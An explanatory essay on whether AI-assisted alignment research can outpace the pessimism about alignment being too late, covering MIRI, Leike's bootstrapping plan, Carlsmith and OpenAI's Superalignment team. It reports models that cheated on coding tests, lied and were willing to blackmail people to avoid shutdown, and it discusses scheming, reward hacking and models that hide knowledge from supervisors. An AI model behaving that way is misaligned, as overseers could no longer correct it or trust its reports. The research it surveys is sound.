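# Can AI-assisted alignment research answer the claim that alignment will not be ready in time?

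## What does it mean to say that alignment will not be ready in time?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably try to do what its developers and users intend. Much of that work concerns today's chatbots and software agents, but the larger worry is superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, which several leading companies are trying to build. In the early 2020s, a number of people in AI safety concluded that alignment research would not get far enough before one of those companies succeeded. Many of them turned from technical research to governance, meaning laws, treaties and public persuasion that could slow the technology down. The best-known reply is that AI systems could do the alignment research themselves, and in 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a plan to build such systems. Whether such a plan answers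 the pessimists depends on exactly what they were claiming.

### Why training on human feedback may stop working

An automated training process sets the hundreds of billions to trillions of numerical weights that determine a modern AI system's behaviour. No one can adjust those weights by hand to give the system a particular goal, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment since about 2003, divides the difficulty into two parts. Outer alignment means picking a goal that would still be good if a very capable system pursued it to the limit, and inner alignment means getting any chosen goal into the system at all. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem, because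 training can only reward behaviour that somebody observes, and a system can behave well in training without having the goal its developers intended.

The most important tool for shaping a model's behaviour has been reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI conceded in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". Its *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) gives the example of a model that writes millions of lines of new and possibly dangerous code, which even experts would struggle to follow. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, later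 compared the situation to first graders supervising people with several doctorates (*IIIc. Superalignment*).

Part of the problem at that point is that human approval does not indicate correct work on hard tasks without clear success criteria, according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Training can also widen the gap between approval and correctness. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a result in which a model trained to satisfy a judge with no reference answer can learn to make its wrong answers more convincing without making them more accurate. The errors could also fool judges from other model families. Those judges were AI models, so the result bears on fallible judges in general and applies to people only by extension. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which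 people who supervise AI agents check less and less, their approvals are used in training as evidence of success, and the training comes to favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

Researchers disagree about how bad this is. MIRI thinks RLHF "breaks down completely" once people cannot understand the solutions they are rating. OpenAI concluded more mildly in December 2023 that naive human supervision "could scale poorly to superhuman models without further work". On OpenAI's view, better methods might still work, so the question becomes whether anyone will finish them soon enough.

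### The premise, step by step

The claim that alignment research will not advance far enough before somebody builds dangerously capable AI usually appears as a premise, in an argument about what people should work on. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. Dangerously capable AI will arrive by some date.
2. Making it safe takes some amount of research.
3. At the present pace, researchers will have done less than that amount by that date.
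4. So effort should move from alignment research to governance, which can push the date back.

The part before the conclusion fits in one line. Let *T* be the number of years left, *W* the research still needed, counted in years of work at today's pace, and *s* the average speed of research from now on, with today's speed set at 1. Alignment comes too late if

*s* × *T* < *W*.

Governance tries to raise *T*. Anything that makes the field more productive raises *s*.

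People who hold the premise have offered loose figures for *T* and *W*. For *T*, most of MIRI's researchers gave dates in a fall 2023 poll for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that roughly matches people across cognitive tasks. The median answer was 9 years away and the mean 14.6. For *W*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in March 2023 that the field of AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its present abilities, and that making superhuman AI safe "could very reasonably take at least half that long". Nobody at MIRI combined these two figures, and AGI is not yet superintelligence. Still, fitting thirty years of work into nine would require research to run a little over three times as fast as it does now. With the mean forecast, it would have to run about twice as fast.

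*W* is by far the less certain of the two numbers. MIRI has also written that the work could easily take "multiple generations of researchers", which would make the required speed-up far higher. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, declined to give a figure. He wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that the field needs breakthroughs "that we can't put a timeline on", so even decades might or might not be enough.

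Yudkowsky argues that alignment has a deadline because a failure with superhuman AI would leave nobody to learn from it. Engineers normally learn from the failures of things already in use, which is how bridges and aircraft gained much of their safety. MIRI adds that many of the relevant problems do not show up in weaker systems, and that watching a system with no real chance of seizing power reveals little about how it would act if it had one. The case for a deadline depends on these two claims. Someone who expects early failures to be survivable and instructive can accept the rest of the argument and still think that much of the research can happen afterwards.

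### Who has argued this

MIRI, the best-known proponent of the premise, came to it from the technical side. Its founders set it up in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality, but Yudkowsky soon decided that this was wrong. By 2020, MIRI's leaders judged that the research push they had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI called it "very unlikely" that the alignment field would progress "quickly enough" to prevent human extinction. It put policy and public communication ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. In *April 2024 Newsletter*, Stewart (2024) wrote that MIRI had grown "increasingly pessimistic that humanity will be able to solve the alignment problem in time".

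Others had made the claim earlier or for different reasons. In November 2022 Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez recommended that 40 to 60 per cent of alignment researchers work on "buying time", up from the roughly 20 per cent they thought were doing so. They assumed that AGI was 5 to 15 years off and that alignment was hard. By "buying time" they mostly meant persuading AI companies and other machine-learning researchers to slow down, and they said they had thought little about governments. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within a few years above 10 per cent and held that, if it came that soon, adequate protection in time was "not realistic". In 2026 Scher and colleagues, who belong to MIRI's governance team, wrote that AI developers are "not on track" to solve alignment before superintelligence. They do not try to prove this, but they cite as evidence that developers have failed at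 easier things, such as stopping users from tricking models into forbidden outputs, or stopping models from lying and from reward hacking. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to track.

The figures people remember for the claim about pace are Aschenbrenner's headcounts from 2023. He wrote that there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers in the world, against 100,000 or more people in machine learning, and that about seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 staff were on the relevant team. These numbers describe the field only as it was that year. They are odd support for a move into governance, because Aschenbrenner drew nearly the opposite lesson. He argued that the problem was solvable, that hardly anyone was working on it, and that good machine-learning researchers should join.

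The conclusion about governance therefore depends on both the premise and governance being a better use of the same people. MIRI granted that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us" but held that every other plan it knew looked worse. Lisa Thiergart, who ran MIRI's research programme, dissented in a footnote to the update because she thought MIRI had more to offer in research in the longer run. A similar disagreement appears in *Seth Herd's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong. One participant objected to the view that AI development should be shut down if alignment is very hard, and that people should work on alignment if it is easier. The participant argued that how hard alignment is doesn't settle whether governments should step in. A person can think catastrophe likely and expect government involvement to make it likelier, or think it fairly unlikely and still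 want governments to end the race between companies.

### Where automation enters

The claim about pace is based on how much work people can do, measured in headcounts, decades and generations of researchers. "The present pace" is the pace of a few hundred people. If AI systems can carry out alignment research, *s* depends instead on how good those systems are and how many copies a company can afford to run.

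Larsen and colleagues had already allowed for this in 2022. They guessed that a year of alignment research with AI assistants could plausibly be worth 5 to 10 years without them. If so, nine such years would be worth 45 to 90 of today's, well beyond the thirty that Yudkowsky's remark suggests. They gave this as a reason *for* buying time, since a year of delay would be worth most once the assistants existed. Automation can also shrink *T*. Scher and colleagues expect that AI systems able to do AI research could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years, and cite independent experts whose median dates for reaching that threshold range from 2028 to 2033.

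MIRI considered this reply and rejected it. Yudkowsky's TIME article mentions OpenAI's intention "to make some future AI do our AI alignment homework" and treats it as grounds for panic. *The Problem* says that plans to align superintelligence with the help of unaligned AI are unsound. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, do think the job needs better researchers than present-day humans, but they propose people with enhanced cognition, for instance through uploading (running a human mind on a computer). MIRI's claim about pace therefore depends on a further claim, that research by AI systems should not count toward the total because nobody could rely on it. Other people who accepted the premise seem to have pictured only human researchers, so automation answers them much more directly than it answers MIRI.

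One objection to the same step does not involve AI labour. A commenter on MIRI's update argued that slow progress so far predicts little. By the commenter's count, only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to alignment, many with the same background assumptions. The commenter added that conceptual advances tend to come suddenly, as special relativity did after physicists had spent decades searching for the ether. On this view *s* could jump without any automation, but nobody can plan on such a jump.

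### What it would take to defeat the premise

Someone who says that AI-assisted research defeats the premise might mean that the premise is false, and that alignment research will be far enough along when dangerous AI arrives. Showing this in advance would require knowing *W*, which no one knows. OpenAI's 2023 standard for success was demanding in the same way, because solving the problem included producing evidence and arguments that would convince the machine-learning and safety communities that it had been solved.

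It is far easier to argue that the premise is unproven. If AI systems have a serious chance of speeding the research up several times over, MIRI claims more than anyone knows when it says "very unlikely". That removes a reason for giving up on technical work, but it leaves the case for governance more or less unchanged. Another commenter on the update thought MIRI overconfident about how hard alignment is, yet put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about one half and considered that more than enough to justify something like a pause in AI development. Scher and colleagues argue for an international halt using a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

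The premise could also be false under certain conditions. Alignment will be ready in time if the AI systems doing the research can be trusted, people can tell their sound results from their merely persuasive ones, and alignment research speeds up enough to stay ahead of capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able. Evidence on each condition can arrive before superintelligence does, so this claim can be checked while the answer is still useful. The claim can also fail on any one condition, and the second is the obvious one to check first. New alignment methods were wanted because people would at some point no longer be able to judge AI systems' outputs, and a method that an AI system proposes is itself an output people have to judge.

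## How could AI systems do the alignment research that humans cannot finish?

In 2022 Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, proposed that researchers build an AI system just aligned and capable enough to speed up the alignment research that its more capable successors will need. He called it an alignment MVP, after the "minimal viable product", software companies' term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. He preferred this goal to solving alignment once and for all. Humanity can solve only a tiny part of all problems, he pointed out, and a complete solution to alignment may lie outside that part. The full solution, if there is one, would come later, with the MVP's help.

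Such a system could fall well short of full alignment and still be useful. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, act in the world or use the open internet. It could even withhold some relevant knowledge, as long as it sometimes gave researchers helpful information. Leike thought that existing methods such as RLHF might be enough to build it, without fundamentally new ideas from humans. For that to work, people must be able to recognise a good alignment proposal, perhaps with help from AI they trust. If they can't, Leike added, human research has the same problem, because nobody will know which human proposals to adopt.

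### Why machines might get further

Leike's practical argument was that alignment teams had more promising projects than people to pursue them. If AI systems could take on some of those projects, an organisation could make progress on alignment by buying more computing power. Spending money on hiring is less effective when few people have the skills. AI systems also work faster than people and can try many things in parallel.

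Leike also argued that an idea is often easier to judge than to produce. He asked what the best of 100 alignment ideas from a future language model would look like, and then the best of 1,000,000. If the quality of the ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 100 will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. Generating 10,000 times as many ideas roughly doubles the best idea's lead over a typical one. This helps a lot if the model's typical idea is nearly good enough, but not if the model never comes near the right sort of idea.

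Someone also has to find the best proposal. A person who spent ten minutes on each of a million proposals would need more than 80 working years, so AI systems would have to do most of the sorting as well. In 2023, Leike told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that he still thought evaluating work was easier than generating it for many tasks, including alignment research. Other researchers doubt this, because a search for proposals that look good will also find bad ones that fool the reviewer.

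### The bootstrapping loop

An alignment MVP is only the start of a process that people in the field call bootstrapping, in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. Leike said in 2023 that today's humans might be unable to work out how to align a superintelligence, but that aligning the next model after the current one is a substantially easier problem. The loop runs like this:

1. Researchers align a system, Agent N, with methods whose results they can check themselves.
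2. Agent N takes over parts of the research, such as writing code, running experiments and proposing ideas, while people review what it produces.
3. People and Agent N use the findings to train and test Agent N+1, which is somewhat more capable.
4. If Agent N+1 passes the tests, it replaces Agent N and takes on a larger share of the work, and the loop starts again.

*Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, an essay on OpenAI's plan, describes a circular problem in which developers need alignment to safely build the automated researcher, but want the automated researcher in order to achieve alignment. The essay proposes starting with a solution that is good enough for a roughly human-level system. One candidate is recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people judge the outputs of the next system. The most serious objection to the plan, the circularity objection, is that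 such an initial solution may not be good enough.

Even with a good start, small failures could add up. If each new agent had a 95 per cent chance of being as well aligned as the one before it, and nobody repaired the failures, the chance of getting through ten generations without one would be about 60 per cent. Supporters of bootstrapping reply that the agents would be looking for such failures. If several agents tended to go wrong in different ways, they could find and fix one another's faults, and errors would then shrink from one generation to the next. For bootstrapping to work, then, each generation must be better at finding faults than at introducing them, and must want to report the ones it finds.

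Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, noted in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that frontier models now help develop their successors, and asked whether they could give alignment researchers the same kind of help.

### Is this path open whenever the human one is?

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that he used to ask the wrong question about how hard alignment is. He had been picturing a "humans-only path", on which people work out how to build an aligned superintelligence using only their own labour. He now thinks the better question is how hard it is to build an alignment MVP first and then finish the work with its help. Carlsmith requires more of an alignment MVP than Leike did. It must safely perform all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts.

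Carlsmith argues that if the humans-only path can succeed, so can the AI-assisted one. An aligned superintelligence would count as an alignment MVP, and some weaker systems plausibly would too, so an alignment MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. People who could build the superintelligence could therefore build the MVP, and with its help they could still do everything they could have done alone, only faster or better.

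The premise that an alignment MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence is true almost by definition, because an aligned superintelligence is one kind of alignment MVP. But the premise would hold even if an aligned superintelligence were the easiest MVP to build, and then the plan wouldn't help. The plan works only if an MVP is *much* easier to build. Carlsmith believes that it is, but he grants that people can dispute this.

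His reason is that he expects a superintelligence to be more likely to scheme, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. It would also be better at undermining the tests people run on it, better at finding strategies nobody had thought to block, and harder to supervise. An AI that did research at the level of top human experts would pose a milder version of each problem.

A critic can answer that nearly all of the difficulty is already present in aligning human-level systems. Inner alignment is unsolved for weak systems as well as strong ones. Nate Soares of MIRI went further, according to a fellow researcher's summary of a conversation with him. He argued that solving alignment means understanding how to control minds, and that any system that understood this well enough to do the hard parts would also be capable of many dangerous things. Soares allowed that weaker models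 might help with brainstorming, summarising and writing, but he did not think those tasks made up most of the difficulty.

Much of this disagreement is about which comes first, AI that is useful for the hard parts of alignment research or AI that is dangerous. Carlsmith calls a range of capability a "sweet spot" if AI systems in it could greatly improve safety but could not disempower humanity, given the precautions in place. He does not claim that this range exists, or that developers would stay in it for long. He expects that any AI able to escape human control could also do top-level alignment research, since a rogue AI would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. This is a good reason to think that AI will be able to do the research before a catastrophe, but no reason to think that the first systems able to do it will be too weak to cause one. Soares could therefore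 accept this argument in full.

#### If people could never finish alone

Carlsmith also suggests that the MVP path may be open when the humans-only path is closed, because people who could never align a superintelligence might still manage to align an MVP. But he notes that this makes most sense if the MVP is at least somewhat better than top humans at the research, since one that was merely more efficient would only speed the work up. If a full solution is beyond human reach, which is the possibility Leike's plan starts from, a system with human-level ability won't find it however fast it runs, unless it first helps to build better researchers that are also aligned. In that case, the bootstrapping loop has to keep working past the human level, where people's checks are weakest.

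If both paths are closed, Carlsmith's alternatives are to never build superintelligence or to wait until human researchers can be enhanced, for instance through uploading. He thinks automated research would be worth having even then, because it could produce evidence that the situation is that bad.

#### If people could finish, but not in time

The "not in time" premise is about speed. Carlsmith's argument about which paths are open says nothing about that, though he also thinks that the MVP path is probably faster. Some arithmetic shows how much faster it could be. Keep *W* for the work still needed and *T* for the years left. Suppose that building an alignment MVP takes people *B* years of work at today's pace, that all of this work counts toward *W*, and that research afterwards runs *k* times as fast. Alignment is then ready in time if

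*B* + (*W* − *B*) / *k* < *T*.

People at MIRI have offered loose figures of thirty years of alignment work and nine years to do it in. On those figures, if research with an alignment MVP runs ten times as fast as today, people have about six years and eight months to build one. If it runs five times as fast, they have three years and nine months. Even with an unlimited speed-up, they have only the nine years. The plan replaces one uncertain quantity, the work needed to align a superintelligence, with another, the work needed to build an alignment MVP. Its supporters believe the second is far smaller, but nobody has measured either.

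Carlsmith points out that hardly anyone imagines humans building superintelligence by hand; people assume that AI systems will gradually take over capabilities research. He also questions the complaint that AI would be doing our alignment "homework", since one rarely hears the same complaint about cancer research. He recognises that this does not answer the critics' main point. He thinks many of them don't object to AI labour as such, but believe that people must make far more progress on alignment before that labour is safe to use, and that supporters of the plan are not planning for that work.

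### How much is left for people to do

An alignment MVP can work under human supervision. Carlsmith distinguishes it from "hand-off", the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in making sure that the AI's research is safe and good. Before hand-off, people who supervise and evaluate the work can still provide part of its safety, and in principle this could remain true even when the automated researchers are well above human level. When to hand off is a separate decision, which weighs the safety that human checking adds against how much it slows the research.

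A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that research which still needs humans isn't really automated, and that a company could not then turn large amounts of computing power into alignment research very fast. The objection has some force, because if checking research takes people a tenth as long as doing it, the same number of people can oversee at most ten times as much research as they could do themselves, however many AI systems they run. But a tenfold limit may not matter much. Fitting thirty years of work into nine requires a speed-up of a little over three, which human checking would allow if it took up to three tenths as long as doing the research.

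Carlsmith answers that people can evaluate the work as it comes out and step in only when they find a problem, so the research never has to pause for their review. This helps if they find problems early. An error they notice after a month may have a month of fast research built on it.

The same reader worried that the argument might unintentionally shift which alignment work happens before the MVP exists and which happens after. Carlsmith replied that anyone with this worry can take "alignment MVP" to mean an AI ready for handoff, and that little in his analysis would change. But that definition sets a higher bar, which makes it harder to defend the claim that an MVP is much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence.

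### Three kinds of work to automate

How well the plan works also depends on what kind of research the AI systems would do. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work. He thinks the three differ in what it takes to automate them and in how much damage a subtly misaligned AI could do while working on them.

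Empirical alignment research means designing and running experiments once somebody has settled what to aim for. For example, an agent might look for training methods that raise a model's score on an alignment benchmark. Empirical research of this kind needs almost the same skills as capabilities research, so Cotton-Barratt expects companies to automate it anyway and sees no need to speed that up. When Anthropic researchers tested AI agents as alignment researchers in August 2026, they gave the agents an empirical task, which was to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy. They chose it partly because public benchmarks for many such failures already existed.

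Designing those benchmarks is currently closely tied to empirical research and is often the hardest part of it, but Cotton-Barratt counts it as conceptual research, along with other theory and judgement about what alignment should mean and how to reach it. Conceptual research is harder to automate because it has no dependable sign of progress to train on. He suggests collecting good examples as training data, building software that gets better research from existing models, and creating benchmarks for conceptual ability itself. Good examples are scarce because alignment is a young field with few experts, and Carlsmith lists this shortage among the ways the plan could fail.

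Carlsmith hopes to get around the problem by automating empirical research first, then using a huge amount of it to improve how people judge AI work, including conceptual work. But somebody must decide what counts as judging well before an automated researcher can improve a method of judging, and under Cotton-Barratt's division that is a conceptual question. People will probably have to answer it themselves the first few times.

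Direct alignment work is the engineering task of making a particular system more aligned, whereas empirical research is science. AI systems can inspect training data, monitor a model during training, or supply the ratings that people would otherwise give in RLHF. Cotton-Barratt imagines that an AI could eventually take part in its own alignment, reflecting on each change to itself instead of having training push it blindly toward a target. He compares this to meditation rather than neurosurgery on oneself. It could apply the system's full intelligence to the problem, but only if the system already cared about being aligned and was honest with itself. He concedes that developers would struggle to be confident of that.

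### What people should do in the meantime

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, addressed whether the plan means human alignment researchers should wait for AI to replace them. In a comment on Leike's 2022 proposal, he said he thought making sure early AI systems can produce good alignment research was about as important as humans doing the research themselves. He also called it a major reason why his own work might not matter in the long run.

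Christiano still saw several reasons to do research in advance. AI systems might be worse at alignment than at causing trouble, or worse at some parts of alignment, in which case human work would still matter. Some research has to happen in sequence, and a field that has done the early steps can make better use of a large amount of AI labour than one that has not. People who are good at alignment can also better judge whether an AI's work is progress, and so can better train it. And if the problem has no solution, it is better to find out early, while there is time to avoid the dangerous kinds of AI. Most of these reasons favour work that makes later automation go better, and Christiano said the best case for doing alignment research by hand is probably that it is a great way to learn how to automate it.

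### Leike's view in January 2026

Leike, by then at Anthropic, returned to the plan in *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026 with the subtitle "But it increasingly looks solvable". He had been nervous earlier in 2025 because companies were training their models with much more reinforcement learning, and several of the resulting models cheated on coding tests, lied, or were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. By the end of the year he was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been.

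Leike changed his mind mostly because of automated auditing. An AI auditor puts the model under test into a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave. Another AI then judges the transcript. On this measure, the Claude models of September 2025 were much more aligned than those of May, and the November model was better still. Simple changes to the training data had nearly eliminated some failures. Leike called the measure very imperfect but the best available. He also said this was alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models produced. He wrote that aligning models whose actions people can't understand remained an unsolved problem.

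Leike thought people could leave that problem to a model, provided it was as good as they were at alignment research and they trusted it more than themselves to do it well. Since the model would work at a human level in their own field, they could follow what it was doing. He thought such a model was in sight. Claude was already writing almost all of his team's research code, running standard experiments mostly on its own and reading most of the transcripts. Since early 2025, Claude models had also been passing the interview that the team used to test how well people brainstorm research ideas.

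The weak point was what Leike calls hard fuzzy tasks, whose results nobody can reliably score. His team had spent a good part of 2025 on them without much progress. He expects to get around many of them by turning research into number-go-up tasks, which have a clear numerical score for success. One such score is the performance gap recovered, the share of the performance gap between a weak supervisor and a fully supervised strong model that a training method closes. Because of this score, Leike counted scalable oversight, the methods that let people judge work too hard for them to judge unaided, among the measurable areas. But the Anthropic researchers who tested AI agents in August 2026 listed scalable oversight as hard to supervise. Both descriptions are fair, because researchers can compute the score only on practice problems whose answers they already know.

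Leike added that decisions needing research taste take up a very small part of his team's time, so automating everything else would still help enormously. A reader replied that this kind of judgement cannot be separated so neatly from the rest of the work. A model that writes a new codebase makes dozens of small, fuzzy choices about what to plot and which patterns to point out, and nobody has time to check them all.

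In an informal poll described in the post, taken around November 2025, alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If that was the most they would give up, and if output rises in proportion to staff, the tools were adding 11 to 33 per cent to each team's output. Doing thirty years of work in nine would take an increase of more than 200 per cent.

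## What did OpenAI's superalignment team attempt, and what became of it?

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team that would try to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". The team planned to first build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, an AI system that proposes, runs and interprets alignment research with little human help. OpenAI would then run many copies of it and use their research to develop an aligned superintelligence. Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its cofounders.

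OpenAI also promised to use 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date" for aligning superintelligence over the four years. It called the new team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute. It considered alignment of superintelligence "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and invited machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to apply.

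### The three technical parts

OpenAI divided the job of aligning the first automated researcher into three parts:

1. **A training method that scales.** Researchers use AI assistants for scalable oversight, and study how a model carries over what it learned on supervised tasks to tasks nobody can supervise.
2. **Validation.** Researchers automate the search for bad behaviour in the trained model, and for signs of trouble in its internal workings.
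3. **Stress tests.** Researchers deliberately train misaligned models and check whether their methods catch the worst kinds of misalignment.

Leike explained the reasoning to Filan that month on the podcast AXRP, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. The team had to distinguish a system that honestly tries to help with alignment research from one that pretends to, while presenting results and techniques that would give it or a related system more power once people adopted them. The two could look the same from outside, so he wanted to keep some tests out of training. If training never rewards a model for passing a test, the test gives independent evidence about which system people have.

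One way to check the AI assistants was to plant mistakes. Researchers take a piece of work, such as computer code, and make a second version with a subtle flaw. They show a person one version at random and measure how often the person finds the flaw, with and without an assistant. They can also train a copy of the model to tell sound versions from flawed ones, then compare its accuracy with how often the original model's critiques mention the flaw. If, for example, the trained copy recognises 90 per cent of the flaws and the critiques mention only 60 per cent, the model has information about many flaws that its critiques leave out. Leike called this difference the discriminator-critique gap and said a large one would be very worrying.

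Filan objected that people might train assistants whose critiques merely sound good, then use those assistants to train others with the same fault. Leike agreed that this was a valid concern and one of the main things the team had to work out. He proposed to measure it with the stress tests, in which researchers would train a model to lie consistently in pursuit of a harmless goal, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase, and see how much effort it took to get the model past their checks. They would not train it to copy itself out of the company's computers, because it might succeed.

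Leike was also willing to make the automated researcher less capable than it could be. He wanted to give it small, well-defined tasks and have people judge each step, so that it would not need long-term goals of its own. A chatbot weakened this way might lose customers to a competitor, but an internal research system only has to be useful to the people running it. Filan pointed out that even a small task like deciding which experiment to run next requires some idea of the overall aim. Leike answered that people could describe the aim in the instructions and train the system on their judgement of each suggestion, without waiting years to see how the project turned out.

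### The deadline

Leike worked backwards from the team's four-year deadline of July 2027. He wanted the team to know by mid-2025 which techniques it would use to align the automated researcher, so that most of the remaining work was engineering. The researcher would then be mostly finished by mid-2026, leaving about a year to use it to align superintelligence.

He expected AI to take over one kind of task after another, until it did 99 or 99.9 per cent of them. If AI does 99 per cent of the work and needs almost no human time to do it, the same people can complete 100 times as much. To fit thirty years of work into nine, AI would have to do only 70 per cent of the work from the start, again with almost no human time.

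The schedule assumed that capable enough models would exist. Leike said his team had tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on alignment research and found it "just not very useful". If models stayed that weak, the project would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent. If the models were ready and the alignment methods were not, OpenAI would have to tell the public that it had missed its goal. He worried more about a case in which nobody could say how aligned a system was, a few experts still had doubts, and each week of delay cost the company a great deal of money.

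### Can a weak supervisor train a stronger model?

The team's best-known experiment tested the first of the three parts. In December 2023 Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues published *Weak-to-strong generalization*. Nobody could yet study people supervising superhuman AI, so they had small models supervise large ones.

For each task, the researchers first trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers. They had it label new examples, then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. They called this result the strong ceiling.

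A student that simply copied its supervisor would do no better than the supervisor. The researchers hoped for more, because a large model has already learned a great deal from its general training on text. The labels might only need to point it to the right task. To measure how far this worked, they defined the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (trained strong model − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

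Each term is a score on the same test. Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60 per cent of the answers right, the student it trained gets 75 per cent, and the strong ceiling is 90 per cent. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 0.5, so the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that only matched its supervisor would have a PGR of 0, and one that reached the ceiling would have a PGR of 1.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in its initial training as the smallest. The results depended heavily on the task:

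| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Best improvement found |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80%, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size | Higher, especially for large students |
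| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | About 10 to 20 percentage points higher |

The large gain on language questions came from changing the training objective to reward the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's. The student then copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. On the preference task, the researchers first trained the student further on the text of the conversations, without showing it which answers people had preferred.

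Burns and colleagues tried a small version of bootstrapping on chess. The smallest model labelled examples to train a slightly larger one, which did the same for the next size up, with two intermediate sizes before the largest model. This worked better than going from the smallest model to the largest in one step. It helped only slightly on language questions and not at all on the preference task, and they concluded that this simple form of bootstrapping would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

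The poor result on preferences matters most for alignment because, of the three tasks, it was the closest to RLHF, the method companies use to align their chatbots. The team also did not train a chatbot with the preference model, so the result doesn't show whether the model's scores would remain as accurate once a chatbot was trained to maximize them.

The researchers described two more ways their set-up may be too easy. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, and so may learn to reproduce human errors, whereas these students had no special skill at imitating smaller models. Their initial training had also included human text on many of the test subjects, but a superhuman model's most important knowledge may not appear in any text, and so could be harder to draw out. The team presented its methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in practice.

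The experiment also did not include a student that was trying to hide what it knew. OpenAI had warned in a footnote to the July announcement that its assumption that models could not detect and undermine their supervision might break down. High PGR scores would usefully show that imperfect labels can bring out what a cooperative model knows, but a scheming model might give its supervisors the answers they expect. Researchers have kept working on weak-to-strong generalization, and in 2026 Anthropic used it to test automated alignment researchers.

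### How the team ended

In November 2023, shortly before the paper appeared, Sutskever and other members of OpenAI's board voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled and Altman returned within days. Sutskever left the board and never returned to work, although he did not formally leave the company until May 2024. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited people familiar with the team who said Sutskever had no part in directing it after that November.

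Leike resigned within days of Sutskever's departure. He wrote on X that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had existed for a little over ten months, and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups.

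About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised 20 per cent. They said it got a much smaller share in the company's quarterly budgets, and managers routinely turned down its requests for more. One said this stopped the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. Five said the trouble got worse after the fight over Altman, but another said it had been there from the start. All of them spoke anonymously and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike's public complaint supports their main claim.

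Part of the difficulty was that nobody had defined the pledge. According to one source, OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the last year. Even on a generous reading, the pledge was a fixed amount, based on the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2 per cent of the new total.

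That summer, five US senators asked OpenAI about its safety practices, including what it was doing to dedicate 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety research, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz. OpenAI answered that it would keep its promise, according to NDTV (2024), and Altman described the promise as covering "safety efforts across the entire company". OpenAI had never reserved the computing power for a single team, so it could fairly count work done by others. But in 2023 it had pledged the 20 per cent to superintelligence alignment and described the safety of current products as separate work, so counting all safety work makes the promise much easier to keep.

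Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike publicly and said that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. They put more weight on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. Leike joined Anthropic later in May "to continue the superalignment mission", as Fortune (2024) quoted him. He said his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research.

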